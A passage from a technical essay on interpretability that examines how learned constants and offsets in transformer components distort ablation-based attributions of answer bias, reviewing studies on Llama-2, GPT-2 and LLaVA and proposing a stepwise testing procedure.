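Moving a constant between layers is harder because the layers in between read it. In a network without normalisation, the next layer's bias can absorb the change. If that layer computes Wh + b and its input h gains a constant t, replacing b with b − Wt gives

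W(h + t) + b − Wt = Wh + b

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares attributions across two networks with identical predictions, one of which receives every input with a constant added and has a bias adjusted to cancel it. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same adjustment for an internal representation. In a transformer, a bias generally can't cancel the constant exactly, because the normalisation before each layer rescales the whole vector by an amount that depends on the input. Two heads in the same layer avoid this problem because their outputs are summed before the next normalisation, so a constant added to one can be subtracted exactly from the other.

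### Value biases in attention heads

That clean case is common in real models. An attention head computes a value vector for each token it can attend to, averages these vectors using its attention weights, and multiplies the average by an output matrix. In some models the value includes a learned constant, the value bias b_V. With a_j for the attention weight on token j, x_j for the head's input at that token, and W_V and W_O for the value and output matrices, the head writes

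Σ a_j (x_j W_V + b_V) W_O = Σ a_j x_j W_V W_O + (Σ a_j) b_V W_O

= Σ a_j x_j W_V W_O + b_V W_O, because Σ a_j = 1

The last term is constant and a layer adds its heads' outputs together, so setting b_V to zero and adding b_V W_O to the layer's output bias doesn't change the model.

Some researchers do this without noticing, because TransformerLens, a library for reading and altering a model's activations, does it by default. Its reference page, *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, gives the same derivation and adds that "it doesn't matter which head a bias is associated with".

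Folding a head's value bias can change the result of zeroing that head. If K's push of 2 comes from its value bias, zeroing K in the original weights lowers d by 2. After the library folds that bias into the layer's output bias, zeroing K leaves d unchanged, because head ablation doesn't alter the output bias. Two researchers could therefore zero K in the same published model and disagree completely about its effect.

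Even a software update could cause this. Version 3 of TransformerLens added a way to load models that keeps the original weights, and users must turn on a compatibility mode to get the old processing. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* describes folding value biases as "Same numerics, fewer parameters". That is true of the model's outputs and of mean ablation, but not of zero ablation on a single head.

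Whether the issue arises depends on the model family. GPT-2 has biases in its attention layers, as *Attention Bias and Positional Encoding (GPT2)* explains. 大橋, 木谷 and colleagues (2026) compared five models in *注意機構における Attention Sink のバイアス項的解釈*. Of these, Qwen2.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B have attention biases, while Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B do not.

A head can have a learned constant even without a value bias. GPT-Neo has no biases on its queries, keys or values, but the normalisation before its attention layers ends by adding a learned vector. A head's value matrix turns that vector into a constant, and TransformerLens creates a value bias to hold it, as described in *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*. The constant depends on both the learned vector, which all the heads in the layer share, and the value matrix, which belongs to one head, so even the original weights don't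 assign it to a single component.

The library also changes constants in a way that can correct an attribution. LayerNorm, the normalisation in GPT-2, subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry, so adding the same number to every entry has no effect on the model. By default, the older loader removes this average from each component's output. Suppose a component adds 0.5 to every entry, and the entries of u, the direction that separates "yes" from "no", sum to 4. The dot product of the component's raw output with u gives a push of 0.5 × 4 = 2 towards "yes", but the final normalisation removes all of it, so zeroing the component correctly shows no effect.

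### Constants that attention produces

大橋 and colleagues also tested whether the offsets from spare attention on the first token act like learned biases, and to what extent. They isolated what the first token adds to each position through attention, then either replaced it in every layer with that layer's average or deleted it. They measured the damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text.

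| Model | Attention biases | Original perplexity | Increase with the average | Increase with deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | no | 6.94 | 0.16 | 2.38 |
| Llama-2-7B | no | 7.00 | 0.28 | 1.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | no | 10.44 | 7.31 | 4.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | yes | 11.25 | 2.31 | 1.31 |
| Pythia-6.9B | yes | 11.81 | 6.81 | 58.19 |

Mistral and Llama-2 need the first token's contribution, but it hardly has to vary. A version of Mistral that gets this contribution from a fixed vector in each layer, instead of from its heads, predicts text almost as well as the original. This change is close to the rewrite of K and U, but in a real network. Zeroing a head in the modified version would remove much less of the constant than in the original.

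The paper suggests that attention on the first token substitutes for missing bias vectors, while models that have biases use it for information that varies. Qwen3 doesn't fit this explanation, since it has no attention biases but substituting the average did more damage than deletion. Most of that damage came from the first 30% of its layers. In the other layers, substituting the average didn't raise perplexity, while deletion still did. The paper did not go through peer review, and it measured general text prediction, so the constants it found need not favour any particular answer.

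### Offsets that cancel

Components can also have large offsets in a model with no answer bias. Without K, the model in the four-input example gets every answer right. Suppose we add two components to that model, A, which contributes +2 on every input, and B, which contributes −2.

| Intervention | d on inputs 1 to 4 | Yes-rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5, 1.5, −1.5, −2.5 | 50% |
| Zero A | 0.5, −0.5, −3.5, −4.5 | 25% |
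| Zero B | 4.5, 3.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 75% |
| Zero A and B | 2.5, 1.5, −1.5, −2.5 | 50% |

Zeroing A creates a bias towards "no", and zeroing B creates one towards "yes". Both results are correct for a model with one offset removed and the other kept. But the intact model has no "yes" bias for A to explain, and mean ablation of either component changes nothing.

If A and B have freely adjustable biases, the loss depends only on their sum, so training does not particularly discourage such pairs. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, would shrink the pair if the developers applied it to bias vectors. It would also tend to spread a useful constant evenly. If two components had to supply a total of 2, for example, the sum of squares would be smallest when each supplied 1.

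Suppose instead that K's push of 2 is divided equally between K and a second constant component. Zeroing either one lowers d by 1, to 3.5, 2.5, −0.5 and −1.5, which reduces the yes-rate from 75% to 50%. Each component therefore looks like the whole cause when measured by the yes-rate, but like half of it when measured by d. Zeroing both also gives a yes-rate of 50%, so the two 25-point drops can't be added together.

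In the linear case, the joint effect on d is the sum of the separate effects, so we learn nothing new about d by zeroing components together. We do need to zero them together to measure their joint effect on the yes-rate, and on d as well when later layers react to a missing offset. The group has to include every place that might hold the constant. If a researcher zeroes all the heads in a layer but leaves its output bias alone, the result will still depend on whether the software folded the value biases into that output bias.

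*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) contains a possible case of cancellation on a larger scale. The "logit lens" converts a model's residual stream into predictions at an intermediate layer, in effect zeroing what later layers would have added. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the researchers kept the last layer and skipped those in between. The resulting predictions systematically favoured some tokens over others. Averaged over text, their probabilities differed from the full model's by about 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. By comparison, the smallest and largest Pythia models they tested differed by 0.0068 bits at their final layers.

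Later layers must therefore remove a strong preference that appears when one reads the stream early. Offsets in later layers could do part of this by cancelling offsets in earlier ones. However, Belrose and colleagues also found that layers represent the same features in different ways, so reading an early layer with the final output matrix could create preferences that the model never had. Their method greatly reduces the bias, but it learns both a constant and a change of coordinates for each layer, so we can't tell from the result how much of the bias was due to offsets.

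### Do constants count as a contribution?

Many researchers think a baseline should preserve constants, because a constant can't explain why one input got "yes" and another got "no", and because other parts of the network may depend on it. Belrose and colleagues make the second point about the logit lens. Folding value biases adds a third reason, because if a constant can sit in any head, or in none, it seems wrong to attribute it to one head.

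The opposing view is that a method that always puts constants back can't find the cause of a constant preference. In the linear K and V example, mean-ablating every component in the network, including the embedding, would remove all information about the input. But d would be 2 on all four inputs, and the yes-rate would be 100%. The bias would remain even after everything that mean ablation counts as a contribution had been removed. Zhou and colleagues take this view in practice when they switch off the MLP vectors and heads that push steadily towards one label.

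Miller and colleagues think the choice of ablation partly defines the task, so they would let the question decide which ablation to use. But choosing zero ablation because the question is about a constant doesn't mean the constant belongs to only one component. Comparing the original model with the rewritten one shows which statements about K depend on how the weights store the constant. For the fourth row, suppose as before that K contributes an average of 2.0 on task questions and 0.3 on general text.

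| Quantity | Original model | Rewritten model |
|---|---|---|
| Average d over the reference set | 2 | 2 |
| Drop in average d from zeroing K and U together | 2 | 2 |
| Drop in d from subtracting K's original offset from the residual stream after the layer | 2 | 2 |
| K's average on task questions minus its average on general text | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Drop in average d from zeroing K | 2 | 0 |
| K's share of the total offset | 100% | 0% |

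The first row is the total offset. With the normalisation scale fixed, it's the average of d over the reference set, so a researcher can measure it from the outputs without any ablation. This constant matters because it accounts for the whole excess of "yes" answers in the example. TransformerLens has a function that adds up the output biases of all layers, and the dot product of that sum with u gives the part of the offset that comes directly from learned biases. The sum includes value biases only after they have been folded into the output biases, and it leaves out offsets that come from behaviour, such as attention to the first token.

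The claim in the third row still holds because it specifies a fixed vector and where to subtract it. "Set K's output to zero" is less specific, because it removes a vector of 2 along u in one model and nothing in the other. Someone repairing a particular model can therefore rely on the measured effect of a particular edit. But the edit doesn't identify the source of the push, because subtracting the same vector from U's output would correct the original model equally well.

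One could object that the developers trained only the model in which K writes the 2, not the rewritten version. This objection has some force in a model without bias vectors. There, a researcher may be able to show that K writes a constant because it attends to the first token, and moving the constant to U would mean adding parameters. But the objection is a claim about the mechanism in those weights, and an attention pattern or an MLP coefficient is better evidence for it than the size of a zero-ablation effect. A claim about which component learned the preference would need evidence from training, such as saved copies of the model from before and after the bias appeared.

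The rewrite rules out the last two rows, K's share of a constant and its rank by zero ablation, as properties of what the model computes. A convention such as always folding the biases only makes researchers agree on their values. Kim observes the same limit in the gradient experiments, where a standard scaling gave identical choices of heads to remove, but removing those heads could still damage the model.

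The difference of 1.7 in the fourth row is an exception. Moving a constant changes K's average by the same amount on task questions and on general text, so the difference between the two averages doesn't change. Mean ablation with an average from general text therefore has the same effect in both models, and the 1.7 can be attributed to K however the weights store the rest of the push. Only the 0.3 that K adds everywhere can't be attributed to a particular component.

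## What published studies of answer bias did and can show

Three studies changed a model's internals to reduce an answer bias and then measured its answers. The biases were a preference for certain labels in Llama-2, for the letter A in GPT-2 and for "yes" in LLaVA. None of the studies tried two of the standard baselines on the same component, so we can only infer from the algebra what another baseline would have shown.

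### Masking steady components in Llama-2

UniBias, which Zhou and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, looks for components that push every input towards the same label. It takes the dot product of each MLP value vector, and of each head's output just before the answer, with the output vectors of the labels. This gives one logit per label. A component counts as biased if it passes three tests on a small set of inputs:

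1. Relatedness: its label logits add up to more than a threshold.
2. Bias: its label logits favour some labels over others by more than a second threshold.
3. Low variance: its contribution hardly changes from input to input.

The third test selects components whose mean ablation would barely change d. If a value vector's coefficient has a standard deviation r times its mean, the variance of its contribution to d is r²b². Zero ablation produces an average squared change in d of b²(1 + r²), while mean ablation over the same inputs produces r²b². The change under zero ablation is 101 times as large when r is 0.1, and 5 times as large when r is 0.5.

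The printed formula for the bias test can't be the one the researchers used. It adds up each label's deviation from the average over all labels, and these deviations always sum to zero, so every component would get the same score. The researchers may have used absolute values, although the paper doesn't mention them.

For heads, the result also depends on whether the researchers took absolute values before or after averaging over inputs. Suppose a head adds 10.5 to the "yes" logit and 9.5 to the "no" logit on true "yes" cases, and the reverse on true "no" cases. Its contribution to d is +1 or −1, like that of component V, which has no bias. But each logit varies by only 5% around 10, so the head passes the low-variance test. If the researchers measured the size of the imbalance on each input and then averaged, the head would look biased. If they averaged each label's logit first, as their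 description suggests, both averages would be 10 and the head would correctly not be classed as biased.

The relatedness test could miss some biased components. A component like K can add 2 to d by raising the "yes" logit by 2, lowering the "no" logit by 2, or raising "yes" by 1 and lowering "no" by 1. All three would affect the answer equally, but the changes to the two logits sum to 2, −2 and 0 respectively, and only the first sum can exceed a positive threshold.

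UniBias then "masks" the selected components by resetting a value vector's coefficient or a head's mask. Zhou and colleagues don't give the new value, but they probably mean zero, which would make masking the same as zero ablation.

They set the thresholds by trying many combinations on 20 labelled inputs per class and keeping the one that left the average label logits most balanced. Balanced scores after masking are therefore not independent evidence that the method found the source of the bias. Any set of steady components whose removal cancels the excess would pass the search. For example, if three components contribute constants of +2, +2 and −2, removing either positive one balances the scores, and the search criterion does not distinguish between them.

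Accuracy on separate test inputs is better evidence. The researchers tested Llama-2 7B on twelve tasks, with one worked example per class in the prompt, and repeated each test five times with different examples. In the table, SST-2 consists of film reviews, TREC consists of questions to classify by the type of answer they need, and WiC consists of sentence pairs to classify by whether a word has the same meaning in both. Domain-context calibration is an existing method that corrects only the model's output probabilities.

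| Accuracy of Llama-2 7B (%) | Average of 12 tasks | SST-2 | TREC | WiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 67.07 | 87.22 | 72.92 | 50.00 |
| Only value vectors masked | 68.39 | 94.17 | 73.04 | 50.88 |
| Only heads masked | 69.69 | 94.22 | 80.68 | 52.76 |
| Both masked (UniBias) | 70.46 | 94.54 | 80.80 | 53.71 |
| Domain-context calibration | 68.70 | 94.15 | 77.16 | 52.40 |

On Llama-2 13B, the average rose from 72.54% to 75.51%. The method also made accuracy less dependent on the choice of examples. On SST-2, the standard deviation over the five repetitions fell from 6.03 points to 0.62.

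The SST-2 results look like the effect of a shifted threshold. Masking only the value vectors raised accuracy by 6.95 points and masking only the heads raised it by 7.00, but masking both raised it by just 7.32. We would expect this if each set pushed towards the favoured label and removing either was enough to bring most wrong answers back over the threshold. Calibration, which doesn't change the model's internals, raised accuracy by 6.93 points. But on TREC, almost all of the improvement came from masking the heads, and calibration achieved only about half of that improvement.

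On WiC, a two-way task, the intact model scored 50.00% with a standard deviation of only 0.16, so it probably gave the same answer nearly every time. Reducing the bias helped little there, perhaps because the model had little evidence to use in its place.

These results show that masking the selected components is useful. They don't show that masking other components would work less well, because the paper compares UniBias with three calibration methods but not with masking the same number of other components. The main results also report accuracy, not how often the model chose each label, so they don't show how much bias remained.

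If the low-variance test worked as intended, mean ablation over the same prompts should produce almost none of these gains, and offset removal should produce nearly all of them. If offset removal produced much less of the gain, the components' variable parts must have been harmful too.

Mean ablation over the same prompts would also miss the head that favours the last example's label (layer 16, head 29), because each repetition used the same examples for every test input. The reference prompts would have to end with different labels to reveal this head's effect. Head 19 in the same layer instead gives more attention to the example whose label is correct, and that attention pattern alone was enough to classify 35 of 40 reviews correctly. Mean ablation within a repetition could therefore make head 19 look important while head 29 appears to have no effect.

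The same head is one of eight that UniBias often selected. In a preliminary test, Zhou and colleagues masked these eight on six tasks without searching again for each task. Average accuracy rose from 70.84% to 73.98%, compared with 74.84% for the full method. The tasks use labels as different as "positive", "yes", "A" and "1", so each head probably doesn't always write the same vector towards one word. The result is easier to explain if the heads copy a label from a certain place in the prompt. Their output would then change from task to task, so an average over several tasks would remove much of the push towards a label that a single-task average preserves.

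### UniBias on newer models

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested UniBias on three newer models in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*. They used it as a comparison for their own method, which trains a model to give the same answer in every option order. In four of their benchmarks the model chooses the better of two responses, and in three it answers four-option questions. They ran every question in all possible orders, 2 for the pairs and 24 for the four-option questions.

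The table gives accuracy and consistency, each averaged over the seven benchmarks. For pairs of responses, consistency is the share of questions on which the model chose the same response in both orders. For four-option questions, it is the share of the 24 orders in which the model gave its most common answer.

| Model | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, UniBias | Consistency, intact | Consistency, UniBias |
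|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.9% | 62.9% | 43.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.7% | 65.3% | 66.9% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.7% | 75.4% | 79.7% | 82.9% |

UniBias helped Llama a lot and the larger Qwen model a little. On Qwen3-8B, consistency fell on five of the seven benchmarks, including from 73.8% to 45.9% on RewardBench, which tests how well models judge responses. Having Llama reason before answering raised its average consistency to 66.7%, more than UniBias did.

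Qwen3-8B's results on JudgeBench, another of the paired tests, show how accuracy can improve while the bias gets worse. Accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.2%, but consistency fell from 45.5% to 26.1%. Together with the share of pairs that the model got right in both orders, these figures allow a breakdown:

| Qwen3-8B on JudgeBench | Intact | UniBias |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders | 16.5% | 14.9% |
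| Wrong in both orders | 29.0% | 11.2% |
| Choice changed with the order | 54.5% | 73.9% |

When the model's choice changes with the order of the answers, it is right in one order and wrong in the other, so the pair counts as half correct. Many pairs that the model had got wrong in both orders moved into this group, which raised the model's accuracy. But it now chose the same letter and position both times in nearly three-quarters of pairs, compared with half for a random guesser.

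Zheng and colleagues warn that masking can remove useful features along with the bias, and the decline in Qwen3-8B fits that. Masking could also have removed too large an offset and created a bias in the other direction. Offset removal on the same components would help distinguish these explanations, because it preserves the variable part. If consistency recovered, the lost information caused the decline, but if it stayed low, the size of the shift would be the more likely cause, and the share of A answers would show its direction. The researchers were also testing a competitor to their own method, so they had less reason to tune it well.

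### GPT-2's preference for the letter A

*Anchored Answers* (Li and Gao, 2024) studied a stronger bias in an older family of models. Li and Gao tested four sizes of GPT-2 on questions with two to five options, keeping only questions whose correct answer was not A. GPT-2 Large still answered A on 97.6% to 100% of them, depending on the dataset. The preference persisted when they filled the questions with random characters or words, most clearly in the two largest models. This is good evidence of a bias toward A that doesn't depend on the question's content.

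To locate it, they applied the logit lens to the output of each MLP layer and subtracted the correct letter's logit from A's. A steady push towards A doesn't cancel in this measure. They then took the ten value vectors with the largest outputs in the layers that favoured A most, and flagged those that favoured A over the correct letter by more than 4. Some of the flagged vectors clearly encode the letter A. In GPT-2 Large, the tokens closest to vector 1541 in layer 34 are " A", "A" and " An".

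Li and Gao's search among value vectors identifies those that push the output towards A, but it doesn't measure how much of the final preference each one causes. In every model, the last one or two layers pushed the output back towards the correct letter, so removing an earlier push might also weaken this correction. The search also can't find a constant stored in an MLP layer's output bias. GPT-2 has learned bias vectors, but Li and Gao leave them out of their equations.

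They didn't ablate the vectors. Instead, they changed each one separately by subtracting the output vector for A and adding eight times the output vector for the correct letter:

new v = v − w(A) + 8w(correct letter)

The table gives results for one edited vector in each model, on the 90% of questions used to find and edit the vectors. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest result across the five datasets.

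| Model | Answered A before the edit | Edited vector | Accuracy after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 32.1–63.0% | layer 9, 1853 | 100% on all five |
| GPT-2 Medium | 81.5–97.4% | layer 20, 3713 | 26.9–99.4% |
| GPT-2 Large | 97.6–100% | layer 34, 1541 | 96.7–100% |
| GPT-2 XL | 17.0–98.0% | layer 44, 4967 | 90.7–100% |

These accuracies are poor evidence about the source of the bias because the researchers measured them only on questions that the model had wrongly answered with A. Accuracy therefore started at 0%, and suppressing A could only raise it. In the two-option dataset, the correct answer was always B, so a model that answered B to everything would score 100%.

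In the four-input example, the intact model gets only input 3 wrong, by answering "yes". An edit that lowers every d by 5 corrects this error, raising accuracy on the selected questions from 0% to 100%. But the edit also changes inputs 1 and 2 to "no", so accuracy on all four inputs falls from 75% to 50%. A test without questions whose correct answer is A would miss this kind of overcorrection.

The second problem is that the edit seems to use the answer key. A model that always chose B would get about a third of the four-option questions right, since the correct answers were spread roughly evenly over B, C and D. With the edit, GPT-2 Small got all of them right, including grade-school science questions. Its average accuracy without the edit was 46.52%, with two worked examples in the prompt. Changing one value vector probably could not supply the missing knowledge. The result would make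 sense if the researchers added the correct letter separately for each question. Their notation supports that reading, since it uses "B/C/D/E" for the correct choice throughout.

The weights in the edit also suggest that it works mainly by promoting the correct letter. Suppose the output vectors for A and the correct letter have the same length l, the cosine of the angle between them is q, and the value vector's coefficient is k. Ignoring normalisation and later layers, subtracting w(A) changes the A-minus-correct difference by −kl²(1 − q), while adding 8w(correct letter) changes it by −8kl²(1 − q). Promoting the correct letter therefore accounts for eight-ninths of the shift, and suppressing A for one-ninth.

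When Li and Gao reduced the weight on the correct letter, the effect of some edits fell sharply. For vector 2859 in GPT-2 Small, accuracy on the two-option questions was 44.6% with a weight of 8, 22.7% with 7 and 7.6% with 6. The smallest weight they tried was 2, so they never tested the edit that only removes A.

Editing a vector that rarely met their criteria for bias could also succeed. Vector 788 in GPT-2 Small met them half as often as vector 1853, but editing it also gave 100% accuracy on every dataset. An edited vector can carry the correct letter into the residual stream if it has a large coefficient when the model is about to answer, whether or not it caused the preference for A.

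The attention experiment also has the weakness of requiring the correct answer in advance. In heads that favoured A, the researchers swapped the attention weight on A with the weight on the correct letter. For head 12 in layer 18 of GPT-2 Medium, this gave 92.47% accuracy on the two-option questions but 1.67% on the five-option ones. In two heads of GPT-2 XL, accuracy stayed below 13% on every dataset. Li and Gao conclude that MLP layers matter more than heads for this bias. But the two edits differ in strength as well as location, because the MLP edit could add as much of the correct letter as the researchers chose, while the swap could only rearrange the head's existing attention weights.

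Setting the coefficient of vector 1541 in GPT-2 Large to zero would be a cleaner test. If the coefficient is steady across the questions, we would expect zero ablation and offset removal to lower the logit of A, while mean ablation over the same questions would do very little. The answers might not change, since a model that chooses A almost every time may favour it by a large margin. The test would therefore need to measure the difference between the logit of A and the average logit of the other letters, on questions whose correct answers include A.

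### Attention and the "yes" bias in LLaVA

Chan and colleagues changed the attention weights in the last quarter of LLaVA's language model, layers 25 to 32. They divided the prompt into system tokens (the start marker and the standard instructions before the picture), image tokens and the user's question. Earlier work had found that system tokens often receive over 70% of the attention in such models. They set the attention on system tokens to zero in one experiment, and in another they also gave the freed attention to the image and the question, in proportion to what each already received.

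| Benchmark | True share of "yes" | Yes-rate, intact | System attention removed | System attention redistributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAF | 34.11% | 44.69% | 43.58% | 32.62% |
| HallusionBench | 42.17% | 89.80% | 89.27% | 59.62% |
| MME | 50.00% | 42.29% | 41.20% | 28.98% |
| NaturalBench | 50.00% | 85.67% | 84.55% | 66.67% |
| SugarCrepe | 50.00% | 92.03% | 91.59% | 85.71% |
| Winoground | 50.00% | 95.38% | 94.81% | 75.38% |

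Removal lowered the yes-rate by at most 1.12 points. Redistribution lowered it by 6 to 30 points. Accuracy rose by about 4 to 8 points on every benchmark except MME, where it fell from 78.98% to 72.83%.

Neither experiment replaces a head's output with a baseline. Write a head's output as S + R, where S comes from the system tokens and R from the image and question. Removal leaves R. If α is the share of attention on system tokens, and redistribution also preserves the proportions within the image and the question, it leaves

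R/(1 − α)

When α is 0.7, that is about 3.3 times R. Zero ablation of the whole head would also remove R and the evidence about the picture that it carries.

The removal experiment still provides evidence about offsets. Like the first token, the system tokens come before the picture and the question, so their vectors are the same for every picture and question, and S is constant if a head gives them a steady share of its attention. Setting the late heads' attention to system tokens to zero removes the offsets that come from those tokens and keeps the rest of the heads' output. Since the yes-rate hardly changed, those offsets are unlikely to be the main source of the "yes" bias.

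On Winoground, the model's scores may be so far above the threshold that a real drop would change few answers. BEAF and MME are better tests because the model often gives both answers, and the yes-rate barely moved there either. Offsets in different heads could also cancel each other out, or later layers could compensate for them. The logit differences would help rule out a large hidden shift, but the main results report only the answers.

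Chan and colleagues argue that redistribution works because attention on system tokens encourages the model to rely on coarse representations, and that moving this attention gives the model finer detail from the image and question. We can check this using their figures. If every reply was "yes" or "no", the yes-rate and accuracy together determine how often the model answered "yes" when the correct answer was "yes" and when it was "no". If we also assume that d is normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, these two rates give the distance between the class averages in standard deviations. Better information about the image should increase this distance, whereas moving the threshold doesn't change it.

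| Benchmark | "Yes" on true "yes" cases | "Yes" on true "no" cases | Distance between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAF | 91.7% → 80.8% | 20.4% → 7.7% | 2.21 → 2.30 |
| HallusionBench | 92.0% → 65.3% | 88.2% → 55.5% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| MME | 71.3% → 51.8% | 13.3% → 6.2% | 1.67 → 1.59 |
| NaturalBench | 95.9% → 82.7% | 75.5% → 50.7% | 1.05 → 0.93 |
| SugarCrepe | 99.6% → 98.5% | 84.5% → 73.0% | 1.60 → 1.55 |
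| Winoground | 98.8% → 83.3% | 92.0% → 67.5% | 0.84 → 0.51 |

The distance barely increased on two benchmarks and fell on the other four. The assumption of normal distributions is rough, especially when a rate is close to 100%, but there is no sign in the figures that redistribution made the model better at telling the cases apart. A threshold shift towards "no" would explain most of the gain in accuracy, as well as the loss on MME, where the model already answered "yes" too rarely.

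Results on POPE fit the same explanation. On the random split, where the model had almost no bias, redistribution lowered the yes-rate from 49.67% to 42.03% and accuracy from 90.40% to 88.70%. On the adversarial split, where the model answered "yes" too often, redistribution raised accuracy from 82.23% to 85.10%.

Chan and colleagues also found that the model's representations of the image and the text became less similar after redistribution. On Winoground, the average cosine similarity between the two in the affected layers fell from 0.137 to 0.090. This drop fits Chan and colleagues' account, but multiplying part of every head's output by about three could change the similarity without adding any detail.

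On HallusionBench, moving attention from the system tokens entirely to the image produced a yes-rate of 65.82%, while moving it entirely to the question produced 39.12%. Removing it without redistributing it had left the rate at 89.27%. The large drops therefore depend on what the researchers amplified, and they don't show that the system tokens were pushing towards "yes". Perhaps the late heads' output from the image and question already leaned towards "no" on average, and redistribution made that lean about three times as strong.

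Amplifying R without removing S would test this. If the yes-rate fell as far as it did under redistribution, the system tokens' contribution would not matter to the result. The closest experiment in the paper doubled the attention on the image alone, and the yes-rate on Winoground fell only from 95.38% to 94.56%. But it did not increase attention on the question, which had the larger effect on HallusionBench.

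We would probably learn little about S from mean ablation. If the late heads' attention to system tokens is steady, replacing S with its average over the benchmark's prompts should change the yes-rate even less than removing it did. Mean ablation of R would keep any average lean towards "no" and remove the information the heads had taken from the particular picture and question. Offset removal on R would remove the average lean and keep that information. If R does lean towards "no", offset removal should raise the yes-rate, and a clear rise would support the idea that redistribution corrected the bias by strengthening an opposing lean towards "no".

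## A procedure for testing and reporting a component's part in answer bias

A researcher has to run at least two baselines on the same component to find a steady push towards one answer. None of these three studies did so. The seven steps here combine the algebra of the earlier sections with controls from recent work, but the sequence as a whole is a proposal, not an established protocol.

Several of the controls come from *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026), an audit of a method that searches Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for attention heads responsible for social bias. The models had to answer questions such as "Who do you think is more trustworthy? Men or women?" Alam counted a reply as unfair if it picked a group and as fair if it declined to. Social bias is prejudice about groups of people, whereas answer bias is an excess of one answer whatever the question, and a model can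 have one without the other. A model that always picked the first group named would have an answer bias towards that position, but Alam's rule would count every reply as unfair. We can therefore learn little about answer bias from the audit's results, although its controls apply to any ablation study.

### Step 1: Measure the bias on balanced inputs

The test starts with a set of questions, half with the correct answer "yes" and half with "no". The tester asks every question with the options in both orders and with at least two pairs of label words, so that a preference for a word or a position isn't mistaken for a preference for agreeing. For each version, the tester records the yes-rate minus the true share of "yes" cases, and the average yes-minus-no logit difference d, calculated separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no".

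Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, measured the bias of twelve language models by total variation distance. For each possible answer, this measure takes the absolute difference between how often the model gives that answer and how often that answer is correct, then adds up the differences and halves the total. It works for any number of options. With two options, it equals the absolute difference between the model's yes-rate and the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes", so a model that swings from too many "yes" answers to too many "no" answers can keep the same score.

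If the prompt contains worked examples, their order needs shuffling too. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, had five models with 8 or 9 billion parameters classify sentences using twenty pairs of label words. Three of the models were diffusion models, which start from blank tokens and fill them in over several passes. One of these, LLaDA-8B-Instruct, had to label positive film reviews "cat" and negative ones "dog" after eight examples, four of each. The order of the examples decided which label it preferred:

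| Order of the eight examples | Share of reviews labelled "cat" |
|---|---|
| Alternating labels | 82% |
| All "cat" examples, then all "dog" examples | 17% |
| Runs of up to three | 47% |

A researcher who used only one order would look for components that favour "cat" with the first order or "dog" with the second. When the direction reverses like this, the researcher should treat the bias in each order separately in the later steps.

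The program that parses the answers can also create a bias. In one of Guo and Yuan's conditions, LLaDA-8B-Base answered "ancient" to all 200 queries, but a parser that checked only the first token counted none of them as "ancient", because the model's vocabulary splits the word in two. Bhatt and Ivanova guard against a related problem by adding the probabilities of "Yes" with and without a leading space. If many answers match neither label, a tester should read some of them before going further.

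### Step 2: Record each component's offset and spread

To measure each component's direct push towards "yes", we run the intact model on the reference set and save every component's output at the position where the answer is due. We then take the dot product of each output with u, the direction that separates "yes" from "no", and divide by the final normalisation scale. The average of a component's values is its direct push, and their standard deviation measures how much that push varies.

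These two numbers predict what the ablations should do if later layers don't react. Without the prediction, a researcher who zeroes a component with an average of 2 and measures a drop of 5 can't tell that the drop is too large.

It helps to average the component's push over ordinary text as well as over the task's questions, because the difference between the two averages comes from the component even if the weights could store the rest of its push elsewhere. If two halves of the reference set disagree about which components have the largest offsets, the set is too small. Alam compared halves in this way for the scores that rank the heads, and they agreed closely, with reliabilities of 0.950 and 0.959 in the two models. When Alam shuffled the fairness labels, the agreement fell to about zero.

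### Step 3: Run zero ablation, mean ablation and offset removal

Apply all three interventions to each candidate, at the same token positions, and record d on every input. Then add the changes from mean ablation and offset removal and compare the sum with the change from zero ablation. If the two are close, the linear account fits the component reasonably well.

A component like K, which writes the same output on every input, always passes this comparison. Subtracting K's offset leaves zero, so offset removal is the same as zero ablation, and mean ablation changes nothing. The effects of offset removal and mean ablation therefore add up exactly to the effect of zero ablation, even if the missing output disrupts a later layer. Only removing the offset in small steps can reveal that disruption.

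An intervention that was never applied gives the same result as ablating a component that has no effect. In one of Alam's early runs, another part of the code silently detached the hooks, the functions that alter activations while the model runs. In a later run, the check for this problem switched the intervention off before the model generated its replies. Alam discarded both runs and then checked the hooks repeatedly during each later experiment. Alam also required that zeroing a set of heads change the text and shift the next-token probabilities by a KL divergence of more than 0.0001.

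That requirement suits zero ablation, but a correct mean ablation of K would fail it, because that ablation should change nothing. A check that works for every baseline is to read the component's output during the run and compare it with the intended value.

The measured effect also depends on which token positions are ablated. Alam zeroed heads at every position during generation, because zeroing them only at the end of the prompt had almost no effect. For a one-word answer, running the intervention once at the final position and once at all positions shows how much of the effect passes through earlier tokens.

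The table shows how to interpret each pattern of results. The sizes are changes in d on individual inputs, not the average change. "Nil" means no larger than the changes produced by ablating random components.

| Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Offset removal | Likely reading | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Nil | Large | A steady push on these inputs, as in K | Remove the offset in steps |
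| Large | Large | Nil | A contribution that varies with the input, as in V | See whether the class averages move closer together |
| Large | Large | Large, and the sum matches | Both a steady push and a varying contribution, as in J | Report the two effects separately |
| Large | Nil with task prompts, large with ordinary text | Large | A steady push that the task or its format triggers | Patch from another format |
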